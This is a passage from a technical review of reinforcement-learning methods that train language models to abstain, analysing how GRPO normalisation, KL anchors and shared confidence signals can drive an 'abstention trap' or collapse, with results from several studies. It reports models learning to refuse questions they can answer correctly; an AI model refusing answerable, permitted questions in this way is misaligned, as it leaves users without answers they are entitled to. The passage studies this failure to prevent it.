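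The order of training therefore matters. If a developer adds a ternary reward after ordinary reinforcement learning, the model may start with almost no abstentions, as in most of Shi and colleagues' results.

A model that rarely abstains at first can still learn to abstain more often if it samples some abstentions that training can reinforce, but this may take longer than the training run allows. *Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to decide when to generate memories that could help with a task, and gives it a token for abstaining. When this token started with a probability near zero, the abstention rate slowly rose to about 21%, but it never reached the rate of an otherwise similar model that started out abstaining about half the time.

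### Teaching abstention before reinforcement learning

One remedy is to begin with supervised training on examples where the right response is "I don't know". If this raises the abstention rate to 30% on every question, about 94% of groups of eight responses contain at least one abstention. Reinforcement learning can then make abstaining more likely on some questions and less likely on others.

Jha and colleagues trained Granite on two versions of the data. In one, they replaced the answers in a random 30% of the training examples with "I don't know". In the other, based on an earlier method called R-Tuning, they replaced the answers only where the original model had been wrong. With both versions, the models abstained often on MATH but also gave far fewer correct answers.

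| Training | a | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 34% |
| Random labels first | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 43% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 61% |

The higher abstention rates cannot be due to the abstention reward, because it was lower in the last two runs. The effect of the starting point is especially clear at a = −0.25, where the R-Tuning version abstained on 81.2% of the problems and the model trained only by reinforcement learning abstained on none.

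Jha and colleagues compare the random-label version with the untrained model and stress that it halved wrong answers while losing about ten points of accuracy. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, the random-label version reduced wrong answers by only 8 points, from 34% to 26%, while correct answers fell by 31 points. Risk rose from 34% to 43%, so the answers the model still gave were less reliable even though it declined 39% of the problems. The R-Tuning version had a higher risk than the untrained model.

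The warm-up got both versions to abstain, but both scored worse than the model that always guessed on the reward scale used to train them. With a = −0.5, the random-label model's average reward was about −0.11 and the R-Tuning model's was about −0.35. The untrained model would have averaged −0.08, and the model that always guessed would have averaged 0.32.

One likely reason for the poor R-Tuning result is that about 60% of the model's responses were "I don't know" after the supervised step. Jha and colleagues think the model could not recover from this, and they suggest using fewer "I don't know" examples. The labels also depended on what the model knew before reinforcement learning. It got 54% of the problems wrong at that point, but reinforcement learning alone reduced this to 34%. R-Tuning would therefore mark many problems as unknown that the model could have learned to solve.

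Supervised training may also have directly made the model worse at mathematics. Jha and colleagues did not report a run that kept the supervised step but left out the "I don't know" labels, which would have separated the two effects. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest the harm can be large. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reference answers to factual questions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, although it never abstained. With R-Tuning labels, accuracy fell to 2.4%, and the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems.

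Wei and colleagues also trained a version on the model's own reasoning. For each question the model could answer, they chose a response that reached the correct answer. For questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, they chose one that ended in "I don't know". This version kept an accuracy of 79.5% on GSM8K and abstained on 0.9% of the problems. Examples in the model's own words may be a safer warm-up, but they did not train this version further with reinforcement learning.

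Other researchers balance answering and abstaining before reinforcement learning starts. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its supervised step, so that the model does not learn to favour one response. *Mem-π* starts its abstention token at a probability of about 50%. The abstention rate then settled within about 100 training steps at 21% to 39%, depending on the test.

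## How advantage normalisation distorts the chosen values

Changing the abstention reward a may have little effect on what a model learns, even when the model samples plenty of abstentions. When GRPO normalises the three reward values, it divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the difference the developer chose between them.

### Groups with two outcomes

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one abstention and seven wrong answers. With a = 0, the abstention's reward is 0.875 above the group mean and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so its advantage is about 2.65. With a = −0.9, the abstention's reward is 0.0875 above the mean, but the standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of ten, so the advantage is still about 2.65.

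| Abstention reward a | Abstention's reward minus the mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| +0.5 | 1.31 | 0.50 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The exact value is √7. If a group of G responses contains k abstentions and the rest are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), which does not depend on the abstention reward a. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling, so any two distinct reward values produce the same advantages.

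At a = −1, all the rewards in the group are equal, so there is no signal. At any higher value the signal has its full strength, so abstention could jump as soon as a rises above −1. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this weakens the signal only when a is extremely close to −1.

In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the correct answer also gets an advantage of 2.65. With a = −0.9, a correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one and an abstention earns only 0.1 more, yet GRPO reinforces the two equally strongly in these groups. It multiplies the differences from the mean by about 1.5 in the group with the correct answer and by about 30 in the group with the abstention.

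### Groups with three outcomes

The size of *a* does matter when a group contains all three outcomes, such as one correct response, one abstention and six wrong responses.

| Abstention reward a | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| −0.9 | +2.64 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 0 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
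| +0.5 | +2.03 | +1.38 | −0.57 |

Normalisation sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, but it preserves the abstention's relative position between a wrong answer and a correct one. Raising the abstention reward a from −0.9 to 0 therefore changes training from weakly discouraging abstention to clearly encouraging it.

The abstention's advantage changes sign at a = −0.71, the average reward of the seven responses that gave an answer. In any group, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when a is above the average reward of the answers, or equivalently when the share of answers that are correct is below the break-even confidence t*. Here that share is one in seven, about 14%. The share is a rough estimate of the model's chance of success, and the sign of the abstention's advantage follows Chow's rule applied to that estimate.

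*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2026) derives the same condition for a scale that gives 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. It treats the negative advantage of abstentions in high-accuracy groups as a bias that punishes "locally rational" caution. This objection is only partly fair, because the advantage turns negative exactly when the group's answers are right more often than t*. But it does apply to a response whose reasoning has gone wrong. That response may have little chance of reaching the right answer even if the other responses to the same question usually do, and the group average hides this.

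Changing a also changes the advantages of the other two outcomes. In the table, the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.64 to 2.03 as a rises from −0.9 to 0.5. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. They tested an abstention reward equal to 1 minus twice the estimated chance of success, so the reward is highest on the hardest questions. If that chance is one in eight, the reward is 0.75, and the correct answer's advantage in this group falls to 1.88. This weakens the signal for a correct answer on the questions where correct answers are rarest. The measured effect was small. Accuracy was 0.76% lower than with the ordinary ternary reward, while a combined measure of how precisely and how completely the model abstained rose by 0.15%.

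### How the division can reverse the average update

Dividing each group's advantages by that group's standard deviation changes how much the group counts in the average. This can reverse the overall direction, even though the division cannot change the sign of any individual advantage.

Suppose a = −0.9 and the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Answering earns −0.6 on average and abstaining earns −0.9, so the model should answer. Among groups of eight with exactly one abstention, 21% have seven wrong answers, which gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. In the other 79%, at least one answer is correct and the abstention's advantage is negative but usually small: −0.25 with one correct answer and −0.48 with two. The abstention's average advantage over all these groups is about +0.22, so GRPO reinforces abstaining. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the average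 would be −0.26 and training would discourage abstaining.

The groups without a correct answer dominate the average because their standard deviation is so small. Researchers had already described a similar effect for binary rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) observed that the division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, and proposed Dr. GRPO, a version without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weight on a small improvement as

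1 / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the chance of a correct response. The weight is 2 at p = 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Without the division it is the same at every level of difficulty. With a ternary reward, the standard deviation also depends on a. A developer who sets a just above −1 to give abstaining a slight edge over guessing therefore magnifies that edge the most.

This reversal does not happen when a = 0. A correct answer is then as far above an abstention as a wrong answer is below it, so the average push changes sign at a 50% chance of success, which is the intended threshold. Normalisation can still change the strength of the push.

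### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues trained with a = 0 and still found that a model can quickly learn to abstain on every question. To see why, they sampled eight responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Natural Questions and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. They set aside uniform groups and groups that mixed only correct and wrong answers, since neither directly teaches the model when to abstain. Most of the remaining groups contained only abstentions and wrong answers.

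In these groups, abstaining has a positive advantage for any a above −1. Gao and colleagues argue that such groups push the model towards abstaining early in training, before it has had time to improve its answers. As abstentions become more common, more groups consist entirely of abstentions and provide no signal. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

Pushing the model to abstain is fine on a question it always gets wrong, but becomes a problem when the push spreads to questions it could answer. This might happen if the choice to answer depends on a bias shared by all questions, like the one Bottman and Oblomkov measured. Normalisation makes the problem worse. With a = 0, an abstention earns 1 more than a wrong answer and a correct answer earns 2 more, but GRPO treats these differences as equal in groups with two outcomes. Relative to groups that train the model to prefer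 correct answers to wrong ones, groups that train it to abstain therefore count twice as much as they would without normalisation.

The table shows each model before and after training with this ternary reward on Natural Questions. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that the training data did not include.

| Model and test | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 6.0 → 53.6 | 38.7 → 34.9 | 55.3 → 11.5 |
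| Qwen, Natural Questions | 32.5 → 83.0 | 23.0 → 11.9 | 44.5 → 5.1 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 0.3 → 57.0 | 55.8 → 39.0 | 43.9 → 4.0 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 21.8 → 67.8 | 43.2 → 25.2 | 35.0 → 7.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.5 → 3.0 | 83.7 → 85.5 | 15.8 → 11.5 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.5 → 3.0 | 89.1 → 88.5 | 10.4 → 8.5 |

Neither of these models is degenerate. Both abstained on most of the Natural Questions but on only 3% of the GSM8K maths problems. Their average reward on Natural Questions rose from −0.17 to 0.23 for Llama and from −0.22 to 0.07 for Qwen, so both did better on the scale used to train them. But they gave fewer correct answers. Qwen answered 37.0% of the questions correctly after training with a binary reward but only 11.9% after training with the ternary one.

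Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions with batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. With the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size. The drop was worst at 64, where the model rapidly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

All three runs used the same reward values, so the scale alone cannot explain why one of them collapsed. Smaller batches make each update noisier, because it averages over fewer questions, and they also mean more updates per pass through the data. If the batch size counts questions, one pass through the 19,200 training questions takes 300 updates at a batch size of 64 and 75 at 256. The learning rate was the same throughout, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

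Zeng and colleagues also found that abstention reached both extremes with fixed rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on competition maths with reward scales equivalent to a = −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Llama's abstention rate surged to 100% during training with the two higher values, while Qwen's stayed near zero.

Much of this contrast could come from the models' abilities. Before training, Qwen averaged about 75% on the five maths tests and Llama 19%. With a = 0, the best policy could well be for Llama to abstain on most of the problems and for Qwen to answer most of them. The runs therefore show that one scale can suit two models very differently, but they do not isolate the effect of normalisation.

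Calculations by Zeng and colleagues also show that abstentions can outweigh correct answers even when a group contains both. In a group with one correct answer, four abstentions and three wrong answers, the abstentions' combined advantage is 0.8 times the correct answer's at a = 0, but 2.3 times at a = 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in the group equally, so removing that step would not change these ratios.

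### When answers become rare

Normalisation can also have the opposite effect. Che and colleagues studied what happens when a model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. They score abstentions 0 and wrong answers −λ.

In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. Normalisation cancels the error penalty λ, just as it cancelled *a* in the first example. A wrong answer therefore counts against answering as much as a correct answer counts in favour, as if λ were 1.

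Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model has a 70% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage of a lone answer is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65, or about +1.06, so GRPO makes answering more likely. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, a correct answer's advantage would be 0.875 and a wrong one's −3.94, for an average of −0.57.

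The learned threshold therefore moves from t* to 50%. With λ = 4.5, t* is about 82%, so GRPO encourages the model to answer questions it has between a 50% and an 82% chance of getting right, even though abstaining would have a higher expected reward.

The same formula implies the reverse for penalties below one. When λ = 1/3 (equivalent to a = −0.5), t* is 25%, so a model should answer a question it has a 40% chance of getting right. But GRPO discourages a model that rarely answers from doing so.

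This happens when the probability of answering, h, is far below 1/G. With groups of eight and h = 1%, about 97% of the groups with any answers have exactly one. If h rises well above 1/G, groups contain several answers, and the penalty affects the threshold again. On a question with a 70% chance of success and λ = 4.5, GRPO therefore encourages answering when answers are rare and discourages it when they are more common.

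Che and colleagues show that if the model can adjust each question separately, these two forces balance at an answer rate roughly proportional to 1/G. The group size then determines how often the model answers these questions, and the penalty has much less influence. They say this produces the hallucinations that the penalty was supposed to prevent. With large groups, however, the balancing rate is low enough that the model would still abstain if it always gave its most probable response. The extra errors would appear when it samples its responses.

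Under GRPO, the penalty's size has little influence even when groups contain several answers. Che and colleagues calculated the push towards abstaining for a question with a 30% chance of success, using groups of 256 and an answer rate of 5%. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push under GRPO, but made it about 87 times as strong under plain policy gradient, which does not normalise within groups.

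### Four ways to estimate the advantage

Che and colleagues compared four estimators, which turn rewards into advantages. Plain policy gradient uses the reward itself. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. GRPO uses the group-normalised advantage, and DAPO does the same but replaces uniform groups.

In the table, p is the chance that an answer is correct, Δ is the expected reward for answering minus that for abstaining, and M is p + (1 − p)λ². For questions on which answering everything would lose reward, the last column shows how quickly the average loss shrinks over t updates as the model stops answering, ignoring logarithmic factors.

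| Estimator | Answer rate h | Push towards answering, in proportion to | Effect on the penalty | Loss after t updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, RLOO | Any | hΔ | Keeps λ | 1/t |
| GRPO | Small, but well above 1/G | √h × Δ/√M | Keeps the threshold, weakens the effect of a larger λ | 1/t² |
| GRPO | Far below 1/G | h(2p − 1)√(G − 1) | Replaces λ with 1 | 1/t |
| DAPO | Far below 1/G | (2p − 1)√(G − 1)/G | Replaces λ with 1 | Exponential |

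A note to the paper's version of this table says that the penalty becomes one in the second row as well. The paper's formula contradicts this, because Δ depends on λ and changes sign at t*. Elsewhere, the paper says that GRPO distorts only the rate of learning at these answer rates, and the table above follows that.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the advantages in Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a factor of G/(G − 1), about 1.14 for a group of eight, so Dr. GRPO also keeps the chosen penalty.

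DAPO removes the groups that contain only abstentions, but this does not correct the distortion. Those groups contribute nothing to the update, so removing them cannot change its average direction. Suppose the model answers with a probability of 0.1% and the group size is eight. About 99.2% of groups then contain only abstentions, and DAPO has to sample about 125 times as many groups for each update. Each update is also about 125 times as strong, so the effect per sampled response is the same. Most of the remaining groups contain a single answer, whose advantage still does not depend on the size of the penalty.

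In practice, developers limit how many extra questions the algorithm may sample, so training can stall once almost every group is uniform. The argument also applies only to filters that discard uniform groups. A filter that required at least one correct response would discard the groups Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap. This would change the average update and remove much of the reason to abstain on questions the model never gets right.

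### Calculations and measurements

The formulas for GRPO with rare answers were derived mathematically. Che and colleagues checked them by listing every possible combination of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in a group and weighting each by its probability. The results matched the formula to three decimal places at λ = 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They used the same method to confirm, to six significant figures, that DAPO's filter leaves the effect per sampled response unchanged. These are exact calculations about a simplified model and don't involve a language model.

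They also took measurements with Qwen2.5 on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a four-parameter answer gate on top of it, using answers they had generated and graded in advance. They tried group sizes of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, the penalty did not change the push, within the tolerance they had set. The answer rate at which GRPO's behaviour changes shifted by a factor of 3.79 between the two group sizes, close to the predicted 4. They could not test DAPO's filter on this data because uniform groups used up the sampling allowance from the first step.

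Their experiments on full language models used RLOO, so normalisation by the standard deviation cannot explain the near-total abstention they found there. For the same reason, the experiments do not test whether GRPO moves a full language model's threshold to 50%. The analysis also omits several features of real training, including clipping and the small constant added to the standard deviation.

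The results of Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because both report successful training with λ = 1, a value that normalisation leaves unchanged. Gao and colleagues also used λ = 1, so a change in the effective penalty cannot have caused their runs to collapse.

Forecasting research provides separate evidence that the division can distort what a model learns. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines models that state a probability for an uncertain event and earn a reward based on what happens. GRPO made their predictions overconfident, while the same algorithm without the division gave well-calibrated predictions. *AlphaBet* (2026) drops the division for this reason when training a forecasting model. It shows that the division leaves the best forecast unchanged only if the spread of scores is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the model may learn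 to be overconfident, underconfident or biased towards particular outcomes.

If the developer stops dividing by the standard deviation, the abstention reward a affects the advantages again in groups with two outcomes. In the first example, the abstention's advantage becomes 0.09 at a = −0.9 and 0.88 at a = 0. But the overall size of the rewards also matters, so the developer has to choose the rewards together with the learning rate and the strength of the KL anchor.

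## Why an abstaining model may not recover

Training can end in near-total abstention even without the division by the standard deviation, when the error penalty λ keeps its chosen size. This happened in the RLOO runs of Che and colleagues. They argue that as a model answers less often, the reward has less effect on whether it starts answering again, and the KL anchor's pull back towards its starting behaviour weakens too.

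### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Think of the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability h. Training adjusts this probability through its log-odds, v = ln(h/(1 − h)), and the logistic function turns the log-odds back into a probability:

h = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

This curve is S-shaped, with a slope of h(1 − h). The same factor weakens the signal when abstentions are rare, and it shrinks just as much when answers are rare. At h = 0.1% the slope is only about 0.001, so changing the log-odds barely changes how often the model answers.

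As before, m is the expected gain from answering rather than abstaining, here p − (1 − p)λ. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is h × m. The reward therefore pushes on v with a strength of

h(1 − h) × m

For the anchor, suppose the starting model answered with probability h₀ and log-odds v₀. The KL divergence between the current gate and the starting one is

h ln(h/h₀) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − h₀))

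Its derivative with respect to h is the difference between the two log-odds, v − v₀. To get the derivative with respect to v, we multiply by the slope again, which gives h(1 − h)(v − v₀). Training subtracts β times the divergence, so the total push on v is

h(1 − h) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The slope multiplies both terms. The table shows the effect on a question with m = −1, for a model that initially answered 88% of the time. The coefficient β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

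| Answer probability h | Slope | Push from the reward | Pull of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.015 |
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 | +0.0004 |

The anchor grows stronger relative to the reward as h falls, but far too slowly to help. The two balance when v is 25 below its starting value, at which point the model answers about once in ten billion attempts.

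The anchor's penalty for total abstention is also limited. A model that never answers has a divergence of ln(1/(1 − h₀)) from its starting point, which is 2.12 if the starting model answers h₀ = 88% of questions. With β = 0.04, the penalty is about 0.085. If the starting model loses more than that per question on average, abstaining on everything scores better even after the penalty. Che and colleagues calculated that, in a model fitted to public leaderboard results, preventing this requires a β of at least 0.116 if the starting model answers 88% of questions and 0.041 if it answers 99.9%. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

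Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. It fails in the same way because its push on v contains the same slope.

Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would change the result. The usual anchor averages over the current model's responses, so answers have little effect on it once the model has stopped giving them. The opposite version averages over the starting model's responses, most of which are answers, and the penalty grows without limit as h approaches zero. Che and colleagues call this version the reverse KL, although other researchers use that name for the usual direction. The penalty's derivative with respect to v is h − h₀, because the slope cancels out.

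In the example above, at h = 0.1%, the reverse KL would pull with a strength of about 0.035, against a push of 0.001 from the reward. The two would balance at an answer probability of about 3.5%. About a quarter of groups of eight would then contain at least one answer, so the model could learn from the rewards for answering. The reverse KL would therefore keep recovery possible, but the model's most probable response would still be "I don't know".

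### Three conditions for collapse

The fading forces alone do not explain why a model would abstain on questions it can solve. On these questions m is positive, so the reward pushes the model to answer. If every question had its own gate, each gate's log-odds would settle at v₀ + m/β, so the gates on solvable questions would stay open. In a simulation by Che and colleagues with β = 0.001, separate gates led to answers on 25.9% of the questions, which was the best possible coverage.

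Collapse requires three conditions together:

- Answering everything loses reward on average. The average of m is negative exactly when the model's mean accuracy is below the break-even confidence t*.
- The questions share a bounded confidence signal. In the simplified model, the log-odds of answering are c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1. The bias c₀ and the gain c₁ are the same for every question.
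- Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training. If the model instead had to answer every time and report a confidence, and developers applied a threshold to that report later, there would be no gate to close.

Suppose 80% of the questions have a 25% chance of success, the other 20% have a 95% chance, and λ is 4.5. Then m is about −3.1 on the hard questions and +0.7 on the easy ones. While the gate is equally open on both kinds, the hard questions push the shared bias down with a weight of 2.5 and the easy ones push it up with a weight of 0.145. The bias therefore falls, and the gate starts to close on the easy questions too.

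The confidence signal could counteract this by opening the gate more on easy questions. But φ never exceeds 1, so the gain has to grow by more than the bias falls, and during a collapse the gain grows only with the logarithm of training time. If the signal is unbounded, a few questions will always have a signal strong enough to open the gate. A simulated model with an unbounded signal recovered the best policy by time 10,000. With a weak bounded signal, abstention was still the most probable response to every question at time 10 million.

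A mean accuracy below t* is necessary for collapse but does not guarantee it. In the main simulations, mean accuracy was 55%. With λ = 1, t* is 50%, so answering every question gained reward and the model did not collapse. With λ = 3.5, t* is 78%, which is above the mean accuracy, yet by time 10 the model's most probable response to at least some questions was an answer. With λ = 4.5, it answered nothing at time 10,000, whether the signal was weak, medium or strong.

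A collapsing model may not become accurate enough to escape, because it can learn to answer better only from the answers it gives, and it gives very few. Che and colleagues simulated a model whose accuracy could rise to 95%. Its mean accuracy had to rise by 27 percentage points to end the accuracy condition, but it had risen by only half a point by the time the average reward had climbed back to zero.

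### Why the reward curve looks healthy

A simplified calculation shows what a developer would see during such a collapse. Suppose all questions share one gate, the average gain m is negative, and the anchor is weak enough to ignore. The log-odds v change at a rate of h(1 − h)m. Multiplying by the slope gives the rate of change of h, which is approximately −|m|h² when h is small. The solution after a long time t is

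h ≈ 1 / (|m|t)

and the average reward, h × m, is then about −1/t. It rises steadily towards zero while the model stops answering. A harsher penalty makes each answer cost more but also makes answers rarer, so it hardly changes the curve.

For the gate with a shared confidence signal, Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t, but no faster than a constant divided by t(log t)². The proof relies on several assumptions, which they checked in each run. In their main simulation, with λ = 4.5, the average reward was −0.0071 at time 100 and −0.0005 at time 1,000. The average reward per answer was below −1 at time 100, so the model was already answering fewer than 1% of the questions.

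A developer watching this curve would see fast progress that levels off just below zero, the reward for never answering. A plot of coverage would show the problem immediately.

The plateau eventually ends because the few remaining answers come increasingly from questions with a favourable confidence signal, where the model is usually right. Once those answers earn a positive reward on average, the push on the shared bias reverses. In the main simulation, this happened at about time 11,500. Reducing β from 0.001 to 0.0001 delayed it by only 3%, which fits the claim that the anchor has almost no effect on recovery.

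Even then, an abstention remained the most probable response to every question until between 30,000 and 50,000. A developer who always takes the most probable response would see no recovery before that, and the training run might end first.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained real models on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA questions designed to cause the collapse. For 80% of the questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the correct answer 15% to 35% of the time. For the other 20%, it was correct at least 90% of the time. The break-even confidence was 81.8% (λ = 4.5).

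The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. A refusal ended the response at once. They trained all the model's parameters for 8,000 steps and repeated the run with three random seeds.

These runs produced the collapse mentioned earlier. On 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to between 0.004 and 0.008 within ten steps, depending on the seed. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002 in all three runs.

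The model could still answer the questions. Its forced-answer accuracy, measured with 256 attempts per question, stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, again depending on the seed, the researchers could be 95% confident at every check that the model's accuracy exceeded t*.

For each seed, the researchers ran a control with the same random numbers. They removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but kept those questions' contribution to the KL anchor. The median answer probability on the 500 solvable questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three controls. The rewards for the low-accuracy questions had therefore closed the gate on the solvable ones, as expected if both kinds of question share a gate.

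The evidence that the reward and the anchor fade together comes from gradients measured at the end of training. On a fixed batch, the reward's gradient was 0 and the anchor's was below 10⁻⁹. In the one control for which the researchers report a figure, the reward's gradient at the same step was 108. The reward's gradient was exactly zero because groups made up only of abstentions are uniform. The measurement confirms that both forces had disappeared, but it does not separate the effect of the flat slope from that of the lack of sampled answers. The researchers also do not report a language-model run with the reverse KL, which would test whether a different anchor prevents the collapse.

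The full-model runs also provide little evidence about the 1/t curve. Average reward rose over the first measurement window in two of the three seeds, and the third model collapsed before the window ended. Training only the four-parameter gate provided a better test, and the predicted limit on the average loss held in every seed in those experiments.

The grader compared text and sometimes rejected a correct answer in an unexpected form, which could have made the hard questions look harder than they were. The researchers checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the model's true accuracy on the hard questions was about 30–35%, compared with a measured 23%. The corrected average for the whole mixture was about 46%, still far below 81.8%, so the accuracy condition did not depend on these errors.

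The result for the larger Qwen2.5-7B comes from a single run. This model was more cautious from the start, answering about half of the questions it could solve when it had the option to refuse. Its median answer probability on solvable questions collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the paired control, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within the same ten steps.

The 7B model recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, so the collapse is not always permanent. Its median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still likely to refuse a sizeable minority of questions it could solve. One seed is not enough to tell whether larger models usually recover or how long they take.

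### A ternary reward without collapse

TruthRL is an obvious challenge to this account, because it uses a ternary reward and reports far fewer wrong answers without blanket abstention. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. They used GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, a batch size of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They prompted the models to reason step by step and to write "I don't know" if uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged whether the answers were correct.

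The table compares the models before and after training. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Neither MuSiQue nor GSM8K was in the training data.

| Model and test | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with documents | 7.7 → 24.0 | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 |
| Qwen, CRAG with documents | 12.6 → 32.3 | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 |
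| Llama, CRAG without documents | 15.4 → 45.0 | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 |
| Qwen, CRAG without documents | 21.3 → 66.4 | 30.6 → 24.9 | 48.1 → 8.7 |
| Qwen, MuSiQue without documents | 15.4 → 91.1 | 7.9 → 3.6 | 76.7 → 5.3 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.7 → 2.7 | 83.0 → 84.6 | 16.3 → 12.7 |

With documents, both models gave more correct answers on CRAG and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Qwen had answered only 7.9% of MuSiQue questions correctly before training, so abstaining on most of them was reasonable, and its 91.1% abstention rate need not indicate a collapse. Three other models with 3 to 32 billion parameters also gave fewer wrong answers on CRAG, and none stopped answering altogether.

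The change in abstention also seemed to depend on the question. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose in groups of sampled responses that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and fell in groups with at least one correct answer. A single bias shared by all questions would push both shares in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the sampled responses themselves determine how a group is classified.

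Che and colleagues give three replies. GRPO's normalisation leaves a penalty of λ = 1 unchanged, so it causes no extra errors. The training data may also fail the accuracy condition, since retrieved documents make questions easier. Finally, where the condition does hold, average reward should rise during a collapse, so a rise is not evidence against one.

The last reply does not fit the results on CRAG. During a collapse, the average reward approaches zero from below. After training, Llama averaged +0.37 on CRAG with documents, which is impossible for a model that hardly ever answers.

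The reply about accuracy is more convincing. With λ = 1, the condition requires the model's mean accuracy to be below 50% when it answers every question. Ordinary test results do not give this accuracy directly, but Che and colleagues point out that it must lie between the share of correct responses and the combined share of correct responses and abstentions. The table applies these bounds to the two sets of experiments, using test results from before training as a stand-in for the training data. The figures for Gao and colleagues come from their Natural Questions runs, which provided no documents.

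| Study and questions | Model | Lowest possible accuracy (%) | Highest possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei et al., CRAG with documents | Llama | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Wei et al., CRAG with documents | Qwen | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Wei et al., CRAG without documents | Llama | 40.1 | 55.5 |
| Wei et al., CRAG without documents | Qwen | 30.6 | 51.9 |
| Gao et al., Natural Questions | Llama | 38.7 | 44.7 |
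| Gao et al., Natural Questions | Qwen | 23.0 | 55.5 |

With documents, both models had accuracy close to or above 50% before training, and they had room to improve. Under the binary reward, which makes a model answer almost everything, Llama reached 60.3% on the same test and Qwen 53.7%. If the ternary reward improved their answers about as much, the accuracy condition soon stopped holding, even if it held at first.

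Llama clearly met the condition on Natural Questions, where its accuracy on the training questions was about 40%. Qwen's range is too wide to show whether it met the condition, but other results suggest that it did. After supervised training on the reference answers, Qwen answered every test question and got 30.1% right. Even after training with the binary reward, it got only 37.0% right.

So Gao and colleagues' ternary runs should have been at risk of collapse, but only the run with a batch size of 64 reached 100% abstention. This is consistent with the condition being necessary but not sufficient for collapse.

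The run that collapsed used the same Llama model, reward values, batch size, learning rate and KL coefficient as Wei and colleagues used. The most obvious differences are the questions and the documents, which affect the accuracy condition. But Gao and colleagues also limited responses to 64 tokens and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate accuracy as the cause.

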